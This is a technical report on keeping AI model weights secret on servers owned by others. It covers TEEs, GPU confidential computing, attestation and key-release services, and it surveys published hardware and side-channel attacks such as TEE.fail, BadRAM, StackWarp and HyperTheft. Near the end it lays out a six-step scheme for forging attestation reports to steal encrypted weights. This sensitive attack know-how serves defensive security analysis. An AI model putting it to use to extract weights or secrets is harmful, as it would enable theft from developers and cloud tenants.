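A tenant without a key service doesn't get that benefit. If the tenant uploads unencrypted weights and skips attestation, the model will still run, but the tenant won't know whether the protections are on, and the owner can copy the weights from the disk. NVIDIA notes that Confidential Containers, a system for running containers inside CVMs, works without attestation unless the program needs secrets.

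### The Anthropic white paper's design

Anthropic and Pattern Labs, a security company since renamed Irregular, sketch a complete system around this exchange. It has three parts: a service that runs the model, a procedure for encrypting the weights, and an environment for building the image.

The first part runs partly outside the TEE and partly inside it. The service provider's programs run outside, where they start the protected program and relay its traffic. A generic loader runs inside, where it fetches the weights, decrypts them and uses them only to run the model. Since the loader contains no secrets and isn't tied to one model, the developer can publish it and rarely has to change it.

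The paper identifies whoever builds the loader as a particular risk. A loader built by the owner could secretly copy the developer's weights, and one built by the developer could secretly log users' prompts. Publishing the source code helps only if the finished program matches it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's first solution is a reproducible build, in which anyone can compile the published code and get an identical file, so each party can confirm the hash independently. They also recommend starting from an empty base image and adding only the libraries the program needs, because a vulnerability in any library inside the TEE could expose the weights.

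The key service could run in one of three places. The easiest is the cloud company's own key-management product, which often supports attestation already. But the cloud company then has access to the keys, and it could bypass the rule "release only to this image" because the rule is a software setting. A thief with the developer's cloud administrator password could also edit the rule and decrypt the weights without breaking any hardware. A separate machine under the developer's control avoids these problems, but the developer has to build and secure it. The third option is to run the key service inside the TEE, so that no person ever holds the key. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the research organization RAND effectively requires this for models that need protection from the most capable states. It is awkward in practice because some current TEEs have no permanent private storage,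 so the keys disappear if the machine shuts down.

The paper suggests keeping the key service for risky models offline except when a server needs to load the weights. This seems sensible, since a large model may need its key only when it starts.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE published the Weight Custody Manifest, an open format for the release policy. Developers who place their weights on customers' machines would no longer each have to invent their own format.

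The manifest identifies a set of weights and lists the approved measurements and the hardware evidence that the key service must demand. The developer and the custodian, who runs the key service, both sign it. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique explains the exchange in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. As in the example above, the key service sends a single-use challenge and encrypts the key for the CVM that answered it. The key service also fixes in advance which manifest it will accept, because otherwise an attacker could write a lenient manifest, sign it correctly and submit it with the request. The CVM must renew its permission regularly, and if the permission lapses, it must stop serving and erase the key.

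The public demonstration tests only the decision logic. When Siddique ran it, it released the key for an approved measurement and withheld it for a changed one. The attestation evidence was synthetic and the key was a placeholder. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the key service and the workload ran in one ordinary Python process. The project's 91 tests also use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. OPAQUE told Pogorelec that it had also run the exchange on a real H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two public clouds, which is better evidence, though the company was testing its own product.

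The erasure rule has the same weakness as the GPU's ready setting, because software inside the CVM has to carry it out. Siddique concedes that a Python program's record of erasing a key doesn't prove that the key has left memory.

### Who the tenant trusts instead of the owner

Attestation lets the developer stop trusting the owner to keep its hands off the weights, but it has to trust several others.

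| Trusted party | What the tenant relies on it to do | What it could do if dishonest or hacked |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-makers (NVIDIA, and Intel or AMD) | Keep signing keys secret and build sound hardware | Certify a fake chip |
| Publisher of reference values (NVIDIA for the GPU) | Approve only sound firmware | Approve firmware with a backdoor |
| Verifier | Check every report honestly | Pass an unprotected machine |
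| Key service | Release the key only after a pass | Give the key to anyone |
| Author of the guest image | Write a program that doesn't leak | Send out the weights from inside the CVM |

NVIDIA can fill the first three roles at once. It makes the GPU, signs the firmware, publishes the values that define good firmware and offers the service that checks a GPU's firmware against those values. An error or backdoor at NVIDIA would pass every GPU check. Even outside evaluators rely on the manufacturers. When the security company CENSUS examined H100s on Google's cloud, it used Intel's and NVIDIA's verification services alongside open-source tools.

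For a developer renting from a competitor, this is probably still a good exchange. NVIDIA doesn't normally have the encrypted weights or control the server, so a backdoor in its firmware would be of little use without the owner's help or a break-in. The key service is a greater danger because anyone who controls it needs only a copy of the encrypted file, which is on the owner's disks, to decrypt the weights. NVIDIA says its design doesn't protect against a malicious guest image or a compromised attestation or key-release administrator.

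### When the owner runs the verifier or supplies the firmware

If the owner runs both the verifier and the key service, attestation no longer protects the developer from the owner. The owner can't forge the chip's signature, but can change the verifier to approve everything.

NVIDIA offers its verifier as a cloud service, as software that runs locally, and as Trust Outpost, a product that organizations install on their own premises. NVIDIA's *Integration Options* gives the cloud service the highest security rating, but for the developer it matters more who controls the verifier. According to NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation*, Trust Outpost stores copies of NVIDIA's reference values and revocation data. A machine owner operating it could therefore perhaps keep using old revocation data after NVIDIA had withdrawn a certificate. A developer can avoid this problem by requesting the raw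 reports and checking them with its own verifier, since the signatures are valid wherever it checks them.

An owner can also influence the check without running it. In the container version of NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the software supplier and the platform operator register the reference values for the guest and the workload image. A developer that doesn't trust the operator has to compare these values with hashes it computed itself. In the virtual-machine version, the developer uploads its keys to an on-premises key-management system. This is safe only if the server's operator can't administer that system, or if the system runs in a CVM that the developer has attested first, as in Confidential AI's design.

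The owner can install the GPU's firmware without much risk to the tenant, because NVIDIA signs it and the GPU measures it. The CVM's boot firmware is a greater concern, because the owner often supplies it. Its hash appears in the CPU's report, so the owner can't swap it unnoticed. But if the developer checks that hash against one the owner provided, a match proves only that the CVM started with the firmware the owner said it would use, which could still contain a backdoor. The developer needs either to supply its own boot firmware or to get the source code, build it and confirm that the hash is the same.

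## What a hostile host can learn through software

After the CVM receives the key to the weights, the owner's software still runs underneath it and can read the staging buffer that holds data on its way to the GPU. A remote administrator who wants the weights or prompts has to try to get them through this software, without physical access to the hardware.

### Testing an H100 from the host's side

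Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University ran probably the most thorough public test of what such an administrator can see, and presented it at the 2026 MLSys conference. Their server had two AMD EPYC processors with SEV-SNP switched on and eight H100s, but they used only one H100 because the server's software couldn't attach several confidential GPUs to one CVM. They tested two CVMs, one with version 550 of NVIDIA's driver and one with version 570.

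Inside the CVM, the team added logging code to the open-source parts of the driver to record what it was sending. From the hypervisor, they copied out the shared memory to see what an attacker would find there. Because CUDA is closed-source, they swapped in a modified copy of the encryption library it uses and recorded the calls.

Gu and colleagues began with the firewall. The host normally reaches a GPU's control registers, small storage slots that hold its settings and status, through a 16-megabyte range of addresses. The researchers wrote a program that read this whole range four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads, with confidential mode off and then on.

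With the mode off, 7.94 percent of the reads (about 330,000) returned a nonzero value, and 80.25 percent returned an error code. With the mode on, 99.78 percent returned zero, 0.19 percent returned errors, and only 1,042 fields returned a nonzero value.

This is good evidence that the firewall hides most of the registers, but nobody outside NVIDIA can say what the remaining 1,042 reveal, because NVIDIA publishes almost nothing about what individual registers do. Some have to stay open so that the host can manage the card. Gu and colleagues called on the company to explain what the exposed ones are for. The scan only read registers, so it doesn't show which ones the host can still write to.

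The firewall also keeps the host out of the protected memory, where the weights are in plaintext. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) explain in *CloakLM* how much an attacker would gain by getting past it. Serving programs such as vLLM store weights in long unbroken stretches of memory and read them in a predictable order, so a raw copy of the memory is enough to work out where each layer begins and the shape of its matrices. CloakLM shuffles the weights to make such a copy harder to interpret, but Jain and colleagues don't claim that this works against someone who has taken over the serving machine's hypervisor.

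### Six routes to the GPU

Gu and colleagues then identified six routes by which data travels between the CVM and the GPU, and checked each for leaks and tampering.

| Route | What it carries | What the host could learn | What the host could disturb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP | The driver's instructions to the processor that manages the GPU | The progress of commands, and sometimes their type | The order of commands, or whether they run at all |
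| Memory transfers through the GSP | Small blocks of data | Roughly how large a transfer is | Nothing found |
| Memory faults | Reports of invalid memory accesses | When a new fault occurs | Nothing found |
| Unified memory | Work that keeps CPU and GPU memory in step | The state of one command queue | That queue's pointers |
| Memory wiping | Orders to overwrite freed memory | The orders themselves | The signal that a wipe has finished |
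| CUDA | Weights, prompts and the programs that process them | Unknown | Unknown |

The most serious confirmed leak was in the commands sent to the GSP. The team decoded the commands using a list of 1,588 command types from NVIDIA's developer kit, then checked what the host could see of the same traffic. The driver encrypts each command's contents but leaves its metadata in plaintext, including a sequence number, a checksum and the number of slots the command fills in the queue. Commands rarely fill more than one slot, so the host can often guess the type of one that does.

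The labels also include two pointers, which mark the next command to write and the next to read. A host that altered them could make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands. Gu and colleagues conclude that this may partly undermine the integrity of what runs, but they don't report using it to extract data or change a model's answer. They recommend encrypting the labels too.

Gu and colleagues found the timing leak by recording all 4,394 transfers between a CVM and the GSP over the CVM's lifetime. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, because the fixed time needed to make a request exceeded the time needed to move the data. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer, so a host that timed the transfers could tell large ones from small ones. The host would learn little about the weights this way, because they should travel through the copy engines instead. Gu and colleagues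 suggest making every request take the same time or adding random delays.

For unified memory, the host could point one of SEC2's queues at its own list of commands, but SEC2 checks signatures and should reject them. The host can read the commands for wiping memory but can't change them. However, it could fake the signal that a wipe has finished, and the driver might then reuse memory that still contains old data. The next tenant probably wouldn't see that data, because the GPU wipes everything again when it resets.

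The researchers report no leak of weights or prompts on any route, but they could only mark the most important one, CUDA, as "unknown" because they couldn't follow the weights through its closed code. They conclude in their conference slides that the system secures bulk data, "but not always the context around it".

Gu and colleagues reported all their findings to NVIDIA's security team. They mention no reply or fix in their paper, but they note that newer drivers have two keys reserved for memory wiping, one of which is still unused. NVIDIA may be planning to encrypt the wipe orders with the unused key.

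### Breaking into the CVM

A host that breaks into the CVM doesn't need to attack the GPU, because the CVM handles the weights before the GPU does and holds the GPU's keys. Researchers have found several ways to break in, mostly through AMD's SEV-SNP.

*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) describes an attack that breaks SEV-SNP using only software. An AMD server processor consists of several smaller chips joined by an internal network, the Infinity Fabric. Routing settings in this network determine whether a request goes to main memory or to a device. The motherboard's boot firmware configures some of these settings, even though SEV-SNP treats that firmware as untrusted.

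SEV-SNP also depends on a reverse map table, which records which virtual machine owns each page of memory. AMD's security processor, a separate processor on the chip, sets up this table when SEV-SNP starts. Schlüter and colleagues found that malicious boot firmware could reroute the security processor's writes to a device, so they never reached the table. The security processor continued as if the setup had succeeded, but the table did not keep the hypervisor out of virtual machines' memory.

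The attackers could then read and write the memory of a victim's CVM. They could also forge attestation reports, so the key service would send the key for the model weights to a machine that only appeared to be running the approved image.

Schlüter and colleagues reported the flaw to AMD in August 2025. AMD acknowledged it and planned to list it publicly as CVE-2025-54510. The paper outlines two fixes. Tenants on AMD machines should find out which firmware version corrects the flaw on their processor and refuse older versions. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) describes a related attack, in which the hypervisor remaps the addresses of internal devices, such as the one that manages power. This makes the security processor write values that the attacker chose.

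*StackWarp* (2026) describes an attack on a running CVM. Programs store the address to return to after each subroutine in an area of memory called the stack, and the processor records the current position in a stack pointer. According to AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*, the chip failed to stop the hypervisor from changing an internal configuration bit. Changing that bit while the CVM ran on the other half of the same processor core could corrupt the CVM's stack pointer.

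A program with the wrong stack pointer may use the wrong data or jump to the wrong code. SecurityWeek's *New ‘StackWarp’ Attack Threatens Confidential VMs on AMD Processors* reports that attackers could run their own code inside the CVM, and that the flaw affects every generation from Zen 1 to Zen 5. AMD has released mitigations.

*StackWarp* mentions an older attack that AMD stopped on Zen 3 with new microcode (low-level instructions that the manufacturer can update) and fixed in Zen 4 chips. AMD has also mitigated a group of older attacks that used malicious interrupts to divert a CVM's program. But new flaws keep appearing. A February bulletin from AMD (2026) lists a firmware bug that let a malicious hypervisor bypass the reverse map table.

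Intel's TDX has had problems too. Gu and colleagues cite studies from 2024 to 2026 in which a host stepped through a TDX virtual machine one instruction at a time, or extracted data using the performance counters of a neighboring core.

### Patterns in encrypted memory

Some attacks leave the CVM's defenses intact and look for patterns in its encrypted memory. This is called a ciphertext side channel.

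The encryption between the CVM and the GPU never uses the same IV twice, so identical blocks look different each time. Memory encryption works differently. The processor has to read and write small blocks in any order, and storing a fresh counter for every block would take space and time. The ciphertext therefore depends only on the key, the value and the address. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HyperTheft*, give the formula, here with *E* for encryption under the CVM's key:

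*c = E(v ⊕ m) ⊕ m, where m = T(a)*

Here *v* is the value, *a* is its address, *T* is a function that turns the address into a mask *m*, and *c* is the ciphertext. If the CVM writes the same value to the same address twice, *c* is the same both times. The host can see whether *c* changed, even though it can't decrypt *c*.

That can be enough to steal a cryptographic key. Careful cryptographic programs take the same time whatever the key is. For each bit, such a program might either swap two numbers or write them back unchanged, in the same number of steps. The ciphertext changes only if the program swapped them, so the host can read the key one bit at a time. According to *Cipherfix* (2022), researchers used this channel to extract keys from well-protected cryptographic software running under SEV-SNP.

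This could threaten a model's weights even if they are safe on the GPU. An owner who had recorded the key service's reply and recovered the CVM's private key could perhaps decrypt the key to the weights, then use it to decrypt the copy of the weights on its own disks.

Yuan and colleagues tried to recover the weights more directly. The weights are already in memory when the model starts, so the program doesn't keep rewriting them. The repeated ciphertexts come from intermediate results, which contain only partial and indirect information about the weights. Recovering every weight exactly seems hopeless, and a few wrong ones among millions can ruin a model.

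The attackers therefore aimed for different weights that do the same job. Before the attack, they trained a second neural network, called a hypernetwork, on their own models. It takes a record of which memory writes repeated and outputs weights for a substitute model. The attackers needed to know what kind of input the victim's model takes, such as chest X-rays, and whether it outputs a category or a number, but not its structure. For a yes-or-no task, they needed to watch only one run.

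Yuan and colleagues generated more than 8,000 sets of weights this way, and the weights reached 77 to 97 percent accuracy on test data. They used existing tools to collect the recordings and focused on interpreting them.

The result doesn't mean that a host can copy a large language model from an H100. The attacked models ran inside CPU TEEs, had far fewer weights and did simpler jobs, such as classifying images. Copying a model that writes text would be much harder. More importantly, an H100 keeps its intermediate results in GPU memory, where the firewall should stop the host from seeing even ciphertext. A server that runs part of the model on the CPU would be more exposed.

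AMD's newer processors have a fix called ciphertext hiding. Asad and colleagues explain that the memory controller prevents anyone else from reading a CVM's ciphertext, so the hypervisor has nothing to compare. The feature is optional, but a tenant can require it before the CVM starts, and the attestation report shows whether it is on. *StackWarp* still describes ciphertext attacks as unmitigated, presumably because many machines lack the feature or leave it off. On those machines, tenants can use software such as *Cipherfix*, which changes programs so that repeated secrets no longer produce repeated ciphertext.

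Intel's TDX and recent versions of SGX use the same kind of memory encryption. Software attacks have so far worked on AMD systems because the hypervisor could read the ciphertext directly. Yuan and colleagues expect attackers to need hardware access on other systems.

### What timing reveals about a language model

AMD doesn't promise to stop a host from learning about a CVM by measuring its activity. Researchers have spied on CVMs through features that monitor and divide up cache and memory bandwidth, which AMD considers out of scope in *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels*. In *SNPeek*, its response to a toolkit for measuring such leaks on production machines, AMD says the techniques were already known. Researchers have also recovered bytes of an encryption key from the processor's power readings. AMD points out that SEV-SNP has an option to block the hypervisor's access to those readings.

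AMD's general advice is to write programs whose timing and sequence of steps don't depend on secrets. Language models mostly meet this standard for their weights, because a matrix multiplication takes the same steps whatever numbers are in the matrix. But the text they write does affect the sequence of steps. A model typically does one round of computation for each token it writes, so the number of rounds depends on the answer's length.

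The host can probably count those rounds. AES-GCM produces ciphertext as long as the plaintext, so the staging buffer reveals how much data passes through it and when. Gu and colleagues didn't test a language model, but their description of the system suggests what a host could learn from one:

- **Model size.** The host can add up the data that the CVM sends to the GPU when it loads the weights. It can also look at the size of the encrypted file on its own disk.
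- **Prompt length.** A longer prompt means a larger input and usually a longer wait before the first token.
- **Answer length.** Each round of computation may cause a small burst of traffic, and the host can count the bursts.
- **Architecture.** The model's size, the number of GPUs and the time per token narrow down the possibilities, especially if the model resembles a public one.

The owner also carries the tenant's network traffic. If the server sends each token to the user as soon as it is ready, the timing and size of the encrypted packets may reveal the answer's length.

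A busy server blurs these signals because it handles many users' requests in the same batch. Tenants can blur them further by sending answers in larger, fixed-size pieces. None of these measurements reveals the weights or the words of a prompt to the owner. They could still reveal how many customers a model has, when those customers use it and roughly how large the model is, which a competitor might find useful.

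Encryption still greatly limits what the host can learn. According to Jain and colleagues, the 2021 Hermes attack reconstructed neural networks from PCIe traffic with no loss of accuracy, but it read the contents of unencrypted packets.

### Spying by a fellow tenant

Another customer on the same server has far less access than the host. The customer doesn't control the hypervisor and can't read the staging buffer, so it has to infer what its neighbor is doing from delays in its own work.

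*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) describes an attack on the GH200, an NVIDIA module that combines an Arm-based CPU with a Hopper GPU. The GPU can be divided into partitions for different customers. It counts how often it uses each region of the CPU's memory, and a driver moves busy pages into the GPU's memory. The partitions share the counters and the driver, so one customer's activity delays the movement of another's pages.

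The spy could time those delays to identify which language model its neighbor was running, with about 90 percent accuracy. It could also estimate the number of tokens processed, with an average error of 4.6. Two programs in different partitions could use the shared counters to send each other about 8,500 bits per second. NVIDIA told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that it doesn't consider this a security issue, because the leak is coarse and customers who don't trust each other don't share NVLink. The researchers reply that the attack doesn't need a shared NVLink connection.

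GPU-CC can't have been on in these tests, since on Hopper it needs an Intel or AMD processor with a CVM. GPU-CC's design should also block this attack, because each CVM gets at least one whole GPU and runs its own copy of the driver.

Giving each tenant a whole GPU doesn't always keep a model private. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) showed in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* that a tenant on one GPU can learn about a model on another. Both GPUs use the same controller to reach the server's main memory. When the victim's GPU writes to many different pages of that memory, the spying tenant's reads slow down, by 80 nanoseconds in one test.

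The slowdown lasts as long as the model is generating its answer, so its duration reveals the answer's length. In tests on five models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the estimated lengths correlated with the true ones at 0.99. Song and colleagues could also tell whether a model had refused a request, with up to 95.5 percent balanced accuracy (guessing would give 50 percent). This works only if the model's refusals are shorter than its other answers.

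The attack also works only if the victim sends data to main memory continuously, as a model does when it is too big for its GPU. A standard production setup, with vLLM and a caching program, sent its data in bursts and leaked nothing measurable. Even under good conditions, the full attack failed on about a third of new victim processes because the spy couldn't tell where one request ended and the next began. Putting the two tenants on separate memory controllers almost eliminated the signal.

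These tests used workstation and server cards from the RTX series. Song and colleagues separated the tenants by process, container or user account rather than by CVM, so GPU-CC was evidently off. Turning it on might not remove the leak, because encrypted data still passes through main memory. But the signal depends on how many different pages the victim uses, and a small staging buffer that the driver keeps reusing would produce a much weaker signal. Someone would have to test whether the leak persists with GPU-CC on.

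Attacks between tenants matter mainly on shared servers. They add little to the danger from the owner, who can watch the traffic directly. A customer that rents every GPU in a data center, as Anthropic does at Colossus 1, has no other tenants to worry about.

### Rowhammer on graphics cards

Rowhammer is a way to change data in memory without writing to it. Reading one row of memory cells very rapidly can make the cells in the next row lose charge, which flips some of their bits. If those bits control who may access what, an attacker can gain access to other people's data.

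In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in the page tables of an RTX A6000, a workstation card that some cloud companies also rent out. Page tables determine which parts of memory each program can reach, so the flips let an ordinary program read and write all of the GPU's memory. The team used this access to steal cryptographic keys and language-model weights from other programs. They also used the GPU to take over the computer it was attached to.

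There are several reasons why this doesn't carry over directly to an H100 or B200:

- **Memory type.** The A6000 uses GDDR6 memory, while the H100 and B200 use high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Lin and colleagues note that nobody has yet demonstrated Rowhammer on server GPUs with HBM.
- **Error correction.** The A6000 had its error correction turned off. This is realistic for that card, because error correction can slow it by up to 10 percent and two cloud companies leave it off by default. Data-center GPUs normally run with it on.
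- **Who can run code.** The attacker needs to run a program on the victim's GPU. Under GPU-CC, the GPU accepts work only from the tenant's CVM, so a hostile host would have to break into the CVM first.

The A6000 is also older than the H100 and lacks GPU-CC, so the attack did not test NVIDIA's protections. HBM may still be vulnerable, though. Lin and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's security notice suggests Rowhammer may affect Hopper and Blackwell GPUs too. When they reported their attack in November 2025, NVIDIA replied that it might update the notice.

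### What outsiders can establish about closed firmware

Outside researchers can find leaks in a closed system, as Gu and colleagues did when they found queue labels in plaintext, but they can't rule out others. They can see only what goes into the GPU and what comes out, and a bug or backdoor might appear only after a command they haven't tried.

The number of published attacks is also a poor measure of how secure a product is. Schlüter and colleagues wanted to examine how Intel and AMD check their internal networks, but gave up on Intel because its mechanism is proprietary and undocumented. AMD publishes more documentation and an open-source version of some of its startup code, so they studied AMD's mechanism and broke it. AMD's longer list of known flaws may partly reflect that its products are easier to study. For the same reason, the short list for NVIDIA's GPUs is only weak evidence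 that their firmware is sound.

Documentation isn't enough either. AMD's documents implied that the routing rules for devices couldn't affect requests to main memory. Schlüter and colleagues had to experiment on a real machine to discover that the rules could.

Gu and colleagues examined one GPU model with two driver versions, and NVIDIA has since changed the design. Its driver code suggests that on Blackwell, SEC2 can start the GSP, a job the FSP does on Hopper. Tenants can't rely on these results for the B200 until someone repeats the tests on it. NVIDIA could answer two of the biggest open questions by documenting the 1,042 exposed registers and publishing the part of CUDA that encrypts and copies user data.

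## What attackers with physical access have achieved

A remote administrator has to work through the hypervisor, but someone standing at the server can observe the signals on its wires. The easiest wires to reach run between the CPU and its main memory, because that memory sits on removable circuit boards called memory modules. The CPU encrypts everything a CVM stores there, but with weaker encryption than the kind that protects data on its way to the GPU.

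### Encryption that repeats itself

The weakness is the one behind the ciphertext side channel: memory encryption is deterministic, so a repeated value at the same address produces a repeated ciphertext. An observer can use the repeats to build a dictionary. Suppose a program keeps a number from 0 to 3 in memory, and the chip's key happens to produce these codes:

| Value | Code at address A | Code at address B |
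|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7F | 30 |
| 1 | C2 | 9E |
| 2 | 19 | D5 |
| 3 | A4 | 68 |

Someone watching the memory wires can work out which encrypted code stands for which value at a given address. Suppose the program's published source code shows that it begins by counting from 0 to 3 at address A. The observer sees the codes 7F, C2, 19 and A4 and records them in order. If the program later writes C2, A4, C2 to the same address, the observer knows that the secret sequence is 1, 3, 1 without learning the key. Address B has different codes, so it needs its own table.

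Intel (2026), in a technical paper on its memory protections, calls this method of encryption a codebook. Intel's chips encrypt memory in 16-byte blocks, each of which can hold about 3.4 × 10³⁸ different values. That should protect the weights as they pass through the CPU's memory, because a block holds eight two-byte weights and nobody could compile a useful dictionary of all the combinations. Cryptographic keys are more exposed because software often processes a key a few bits at a time, and a few bits have only a few possible values.

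Intel's version of SGX for personal computers encrypted each value together with a counter that changed with every write, so a repeated value gave a new ciphertext each time (Sakurai, 2026, *TEE Anchor*). Intel has discontinued that version, partly because it was slow. According to *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, the server version dropped the counter so that it could encrypt up to 1 terabyte of memory, compared with 512 megabytes for the older version. The processor fetches memory in lines of 64 bytes, and a terabyte contains about 17 billion of them. Each line would need its own counter, and the chip would also have to stop attackers from resetting the counters to earlier values.

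The server chips also lost integrity and replay protection for memory, so an attacker with access to the memory wires may be able to alter a stored line or restore an old version of it. The link to the GPU has both protections, through its tags and counters.

Intel's paper rates the protection of memory against software attacks as complete. Against physical attacks, it rates confidentiality as "partial", replay protection as absent, and integrity protection as absent in the ordinary mode and partial in a stronger one. Intel explains that the encryption works best against an attacker who sees the ciphertext only once, as in a cold-boot attack. An attacker who can keep watching while the data changes can build a dictionary of ciphertexts.

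### Redirecting memory

Two groups of researchers published four attacks on server memory in less than a year. The times for WireTap and TEE.fail come from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an assessment by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual.

| Attack | Disclosed | What it broke | Equipment | Access | Firmware fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | Late 2024 | AMD SEV-SNP | About $10 | Brief, to a memory module | Yes |
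| Battering RAM | September 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Brief, to the motherboard | No |
| WireTap | September 2025 | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | Under 45 minutes | No |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | About 15 minutes | No |

BadRAM exploited a small record of each memory module's size, which the processor reads when it starts. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) explains that the attackers doubled the recorded size, so two addresses led to the same memory cells. SEV-SNP stopped the hypervisor from writing to a CVM's memory through the proper address, but not through the second address, called an alias.

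According to Wilke's dissertation, the attack restored the hypervisor's ability to change a CVM's encrypted memory and produced forged attestation reports. Intel's SGX and TDX resisted it because they already checked for aliases at startup.

AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* rates the flaw behind BadRAM as medium severity and lists ways to mount the attack without touching the machine. An attacker can do so by controlling updates to the boot firmware, or by controlling the operating system if the memory modules don't lock their size records. A remote administrator could therefore have used BadRAM on some servers. AMD released firmware that checks for memory aliases at startup, and SecurityWeek reports that the researchers confirmed it works. According to Asad and colleagues, the attestation report now records that the check has run, so a tenant can require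 it.

For the Battering RAM attack, researchers at KU Leuven and two British universities built an interposer that passes the startup check by behaving like ordinary wiring while the server starts. After the check, someone flips a switch, and the interposer begins redirecting protected addresses to memory that the attacker controls. SecurityWeek's *Battering RAM Attack Breaks Intel and AMD Security Tech With $50 Device* reports that the attackers could read any SGX-protected memory in plaintext, and that they broke SEV-SNP's attestation on fully patched machines.

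On SGX, moving ciphertext around can reveal plaintext because all the protected programs on a machine share one encryption key. An attacker who controls where memory requests go can get the processor to decrypt a victim's data for a program the attacker wrote.

The interposer worked only with DDR4, an older type of memory, though the researchers expect that a more advanced interposer could handle DDR5. The existing one would not work on Intel servers with confidential GPUs, because GPU-CC needs TDX on those servers and Intel's TDX processors use DDR5. Some AMD servers with SEV-SNP still use DDR4.

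### Listening to memory

WireTap and TEE.fail come from researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University. Their interposers record the encrypted traffic without altering anything, and the attackers build dictionaries from the recordings.

WireTap came first and extracted the key that signs SGX attestation reports, while the machine still had fully trusted status (The Hacker News, 2025). The researchers tried the stolen key on four blockchain networks that let anyone contribute a server that passes attestation. They used a forged report to join the test version of one network, Secret, and received the seed for its encryption keys. On another, Crust, they faked proofs that a server was storing customers' files, according to SecurityWeek.

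These networks are a good test case for AI because the server's owner is the person the protection is supposed to keep out, just as when a developer rents servers from a rival.

Four weeks later the group published TEE.fail, an attack on DDR5 memory, which the processors paired with confidential GPUs use. Intel lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as affected, and Chuang and colleagues also attacked AMD's Zen 5. Earlier research had put the cost of equipment for such an attack at around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 with secondhand parts, and they say a hobbyist could do the same.

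The attacker also has to control the server's operating system to steer the victim's data to the part of memory they are observing. This is a real obstacle for someone who breaks into the data center, but the owner of the machines already has that control.

### From one signature to a fake CVM

Chuang and colleagues targeted the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), on which all of Intel's attestation depends. A small Intel program on each server, the Provisioning Certification Enclave, holds this key. Intel certifies the PCK, and the PCK certifies the keys that sign the machine's reports. Both SGX and TDX use this arrangement, so even a tenant who uses only TDX depends on an SGX program to keep the key secret.

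The enclave uses the PCK whenever it signs something. In the standard signature scheme, ECDSA, it first picks a secret one-time number *k*. It multiplies a fixed point on a curve by *k*, which gives a public number *r*. It then computes a second public number:

*s = k⁻¹(h + r·d) mod n*

Here *h* is the hash of the message, *d* is the private key and *n* is a public constant. Anyone who learns *k* for a single signature can rearrange the equation to get the private key:

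*d = r⁻¹(s·k − h) mod n*

The weak point is the multiplication by *k*. The program processes *k* a few bits at a time, using one entry from a small precomputed table for each group. Chuang and colleagues recorded the ciphertext of each table entry, then used these records to identify which entry the program used at each step. Each match revealed a few more bits of *k*, and a single signature was enough to recover it.

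With the PCK, the attackers could certify their own signing keys and use them on any computer to sign any SGX or TDX report. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes a forged TDX report that contained nonsensical measurements but still passed Intel's verification at the highest trust level, "UpToDate", so a developer who insists on the latest firmware would have accepted it.

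Better protection for Intel's enclave wouldn't be enough, because other programs keep secrets in memory too. Chuang and colleagues showed this in one test by taking a private key directly from a Secret server's own program, without attacking the PCK. They used that key to get the master key for the whole network.

They also attacked a CVM on an AMD Zen 5 processor with ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from comparing ciphertexts. Ciphertext hiding did not prevent the attack, because the interposer reads the ciphertext from the wires. The team extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, even though the code they attacked was written to take the same time for every key.

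The AMD result is narrower than the Intel one. Chuang and colleagues stole a secret from inside one CVM but didn't forge AMD's attestation reports. Those reports come from a separate security processor, whereas Intel's attestation key passes through main memory, where an interposer can capture traces of it. This difference may matter little to a tenant whose CVM holds the key to its model weights, because a similar attack could steal that key.

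### The borrowed GPU report

A forged CPU report is not enough if the tenant also demands a report from the GPU. NVIDIA's signing key is inside the GPU, where an interposer on the CPU's memory can't reach it. Chuang and colleagues didn't need the key, because they could present a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer as if it came from their own.

The demonstration used dstack, a kit from Phala Network for running programs in TDX virtual machines. The attack targeted two programs built on dstack, one that hosts programming notebooks and one that provides a chat interface to a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no TEE protection.

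The same method should work against the developer in the earlier example, who keeps the key to its weights in a key service and has put the encrypted weights on the owner's disks. Suppose the server uses Intel processors:

1. The owner takes one server aside and extracts its PCK.
2. It starts an ordinary, unprotected virtual machine and asks the key service for the key to the weights.
3. The key service sends a nonce. The owner forges a TDX report that contains the nonce, the hash of the developer's approved image and a public key that the owner has just made. The hash isn't secret, because the owner has a copy of the image.
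4. The owner forwards the nonce to real GPUs in confidential mode on another machine and passes on the reports they sign.
5. Both sets of reports pass. The key service encrypts the key to the weights with the owner's public key and sends it.
6. The owner decrypts it, then decrypts the weights on its own disks.

Chuang and colleagues demonstrated the two hard parts of this attack, forging the CPU report and borrowing the GPU report, but they didn't use it to steal a model. The attack doesn't involve the GPU's firewall, encrypted link or plaintext memory, because the attacker gets the weights before any protected GPU has loaded them.

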